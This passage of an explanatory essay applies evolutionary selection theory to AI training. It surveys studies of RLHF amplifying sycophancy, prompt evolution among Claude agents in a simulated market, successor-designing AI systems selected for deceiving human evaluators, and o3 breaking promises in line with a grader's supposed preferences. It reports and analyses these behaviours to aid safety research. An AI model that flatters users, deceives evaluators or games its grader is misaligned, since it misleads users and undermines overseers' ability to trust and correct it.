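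Answers also don't reproduce. An update changes the network's weights, which affect the answers to every prompt. Soubki and colleagues measured traits on prompts kept out of training, so those answers never earned a reward, and their probabilities changed because of what the model had learned from other prompts. This effect can give two answers with identical traits different values of ω, and the covariance matrix of the traits doesn't capture it.

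Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a covariance that does give a forecast, by assuming an idealised form of training. Training maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from the original model. The best solution multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(kr) and rescales the total to 1, where r is the reward and k is the strength of training. Reward therefore acts as Malthusian log-fitness, and k acts like the number of generations of selection. For small k, the change in a trait is

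Δs̄ ≈ k Cov(s, r)

Every term on the right side of the equation is known before training starts. If a share p of answers agree with a user's mistake, and those answers earn d more reward on average than answers that correct it, p changes by kp(1 − p)d. With k = 0.1 and d = 0.5, agreement rises from 20% to about 20.8%. If only 0.1% of answers agreed at the start, the rise would be about 0.005 percentage points, because there would be so little variation to select from.

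Shapira and colleagues then tested reward models, which are trained on human preferences to score answers. They used prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's answer. For 30–40% of the prompts, the average reward was higher for agreeing with the user than for correcting them. When they selected the highest-scoring of N answers, sycophancy increased with N on these prompts and decreased on the others.

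This forecast has limits like those of the local approximation in biology. Under strong selection, a few answers with very high rewards can outweigh the average difference and reverse the direction of change. The formula also treats each prompt separately, whereas real training adjusts weights shared across prompts.

### A market that selects prompts

Selection can also act on AI agents without any training. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) created populations of 20 agents that all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions each agent receives before a task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same calculation, which involved multiplying five-digit numbers.

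Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer. One market fined them 500 for a wrong answer. Another had no fine for mistakes but charged 1 unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) an agent wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, with a prompt reworded from that of one of the five most profitable survivors. In a neutral condition without money, reworded copies of random agents replaced two other random agents each round. The agents never learned the payment rules and had no memory of earlier rounds.

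The table shows averages over ten runs per condition.

| Condition | Share of correct answers, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 0.37 to 0.94 | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 0.37 to 0.10 | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 0.38 to 0.67 | 310 to 383 |

Selection was strong in both markets. An agent needed to be right 80% of the time to break even under the fines, so an average first-round agent would have gone bankrupt in about five rounds. The token charge would have bankrupted it just as quickly. Even in the last round, the average agent in the token market wrote 160 tokens to earn 100 units, so it still lost money.

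The collapse in accuracy was a correlated response. The token market did not select directly on accuracy, but agents that wrote less also made more mistakes, because they skipped the working. One surviving prompt began "You are a silent calculator". Accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82 across all 1,751 agents, and it was almost as strong in the neutral condition. Pilgrim and colleagues did not measure how closely the reworded copies resembled their parents, so their correlation is closer to P than to G.

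The neutral condition shows why a change in a population isn't enough to demonstrate selection. Accuracy rose there too, although the rise was not statistically significant. The model that reworded the prompts may have tended to make them more elaborate, which would be a transmission effect. Such a bias could account for about half the rise in accuracy under the fines, but it can't explain the fall in accuracy in the token market.

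In eight of the ten token-market runs, every surviving agent descended from a single founder. Any unusual feature of that founder's prompt could therefore have spread, whether or not it saved tokens.

### AI systems that design their successors

A reworded prompt usually stays close to the original, but an AI system that designs its own successor might change almost everything at once. Harris models this with a branching tree of programs. Each program has fixed probabilities of designing particular successors, and no lineage returns to an earlier design. Fitness is the amount of computing power people allocate to a program's descendants.

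Fitness need not rise in this model. Suppose each program can design only one successor, and each successor is half as fit as its parent. All the programs in a generation are identical, so the covariance term in the Price equation is zero and the whole decline comes from transmission. In biology, transmission effects are usually small because mutations are small, but nothing in Harris's model limits their size. The slope of log fitness around the average program also predicts little, because a successor may differ from its parent in every respect.

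How many descendants a program has in the long run depends on its lineage exponent, the factor by which its descendants multiply per generation. As with survival of the flattest, the fittest individual may not found the most successful lineage. For example, a program with a fitness of 3 whose descendants all have a fitness of 1 leaves three descendants after ten generations, while one with a fitness of 1.5 leaves about 58 if its descendants are equally fit.

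Harris first considers a modest safeguard, in which every program has at least a fixed probability, η, of designing a successor as fit as itself. The long-run geometric mean of the population's fitness is then at least ηf*, where f* is the upper limit of the fitness programs can reach. With η = 0.1 and f* = 2, this guarantees a mean of only 0.2, and average fitness can keep rising and falling.

A stronger condition restores convergence. Every program must have a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness as the original and only ever produces copies of itself. If fitness also has an upper limit, the population's average fitness converges to f*.

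To see why, suppose f* = 2 and η = 0.1. Locked copies with a fitness above 1.9 multiply by more than 1.9 each generation, faster than any program with a fitness of 1.9 or less. Unlocked programs with a fitness above 1.9 add at least 10% of their offspring to this locked group, so the rest multiply by at most 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. The locked group therefore takes over, and the same argument works for any threshold closer to 2.

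Eventually, almost the whole population consists of copies that never design anything new. The guarantee fails if fitness has no upper limit, because a new program may be so fit that it outcompetes all of these earlier copies, and most of its own offspring may be useless.

Convergence to high fitness is good for people only if they allocate computing power to the right programs. Harris considers a case where fitness is the sum of a program's real capability and its success at deceiving human evaluators. If capability contributes at most 3 and deception at most 1, the highest possible fitness is 4, which requires the maximum of both. Under locking, selection therefore drives both to their limits, even though deception contributes much less.

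The proof assumes that a program's deceptiveness has no effect on how capable its successors are, and that its capability has no effect on how deceptive they are. If the best deceivers were poor designers, the population might settle on a different combination of the two traits. Harris also leaves out communication between programs, strategic behaviour and the merging of designs.

Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement. Programs might still exploit flaws in the tests, but selection would no longer favour deceiving people in particular. Even if average fitness were high, a single bad program could cause a disaster if there were no limit to the harm it could do.

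### Motives that earn the same reward

Deception is an advantage in Harris's model because evaluators make mistakes. But even when they make none, selection can't distinguish a system that wants to do the task from one that wants a good score. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out that the two behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended. They call a model a reward-seeker to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The works they cite for the idea include the behavioural selection model, which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in 2025.

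Selection favours neither motive while both earn the same rewards, as with a finch's motives for eating the same seeds. But a small difference in reward can make selection favour reward-seekers, which developers don't want. For example, if the grader makes a mistake on 2% of tasks, only reward-seekers give the answer it marks as correct on those tasks, and models multiply in proportion to their reward, then the ratio of reward-seekers to other models doubles about every 34 rounds.

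The usual remedy for a wrong motive is more varied training. Højmark and colleagues mention a game-playing agent that earned rewards for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right, where the coin always was. Training it on levels with the coin elsewhere would penalise that habit. More varied training may fail with a reward-seeker, because a model that correctly anticipates the grader will score well in the new situations too.

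In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva (2026) proves a related limit on what models learn about the world. If two situations lead to the same next word in every training context, a model can treat them as one without increasing its training loss, and the simplest model with the lowest possible loss does so. It will then make mistakes on later tasks where the difference matters. Selection among models on those tasks can recover the distinction if models vary in whether they make it and their successors inherit this trait.

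Højmark and colleagues separated the two motives by training two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set stated that the grader rewarded completing tasks and that the company's leadership preferred honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise.

| Version of OpenAI's o3 model | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
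|---|---|---|
| Earlier in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Later in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

Both versions came from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. The later version's behaviour depended far more on the grader's supposed preferences than the earlier one's. The tendency to side with the grader also rose during training on average across 14 coding evaluations, though not equally in all of them. Separately, an open-weight model trained to cheat on tests was more than twice as sensitive to the grader's preferences as the original model.

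The method still can't distinguish between some motives. A model might want the grader's approval for its own sake, or it might seek approval to stop developers from changing some other goal. Models with either motive would respond to the documents in the same way, but they could act very differently once no grader was watching.
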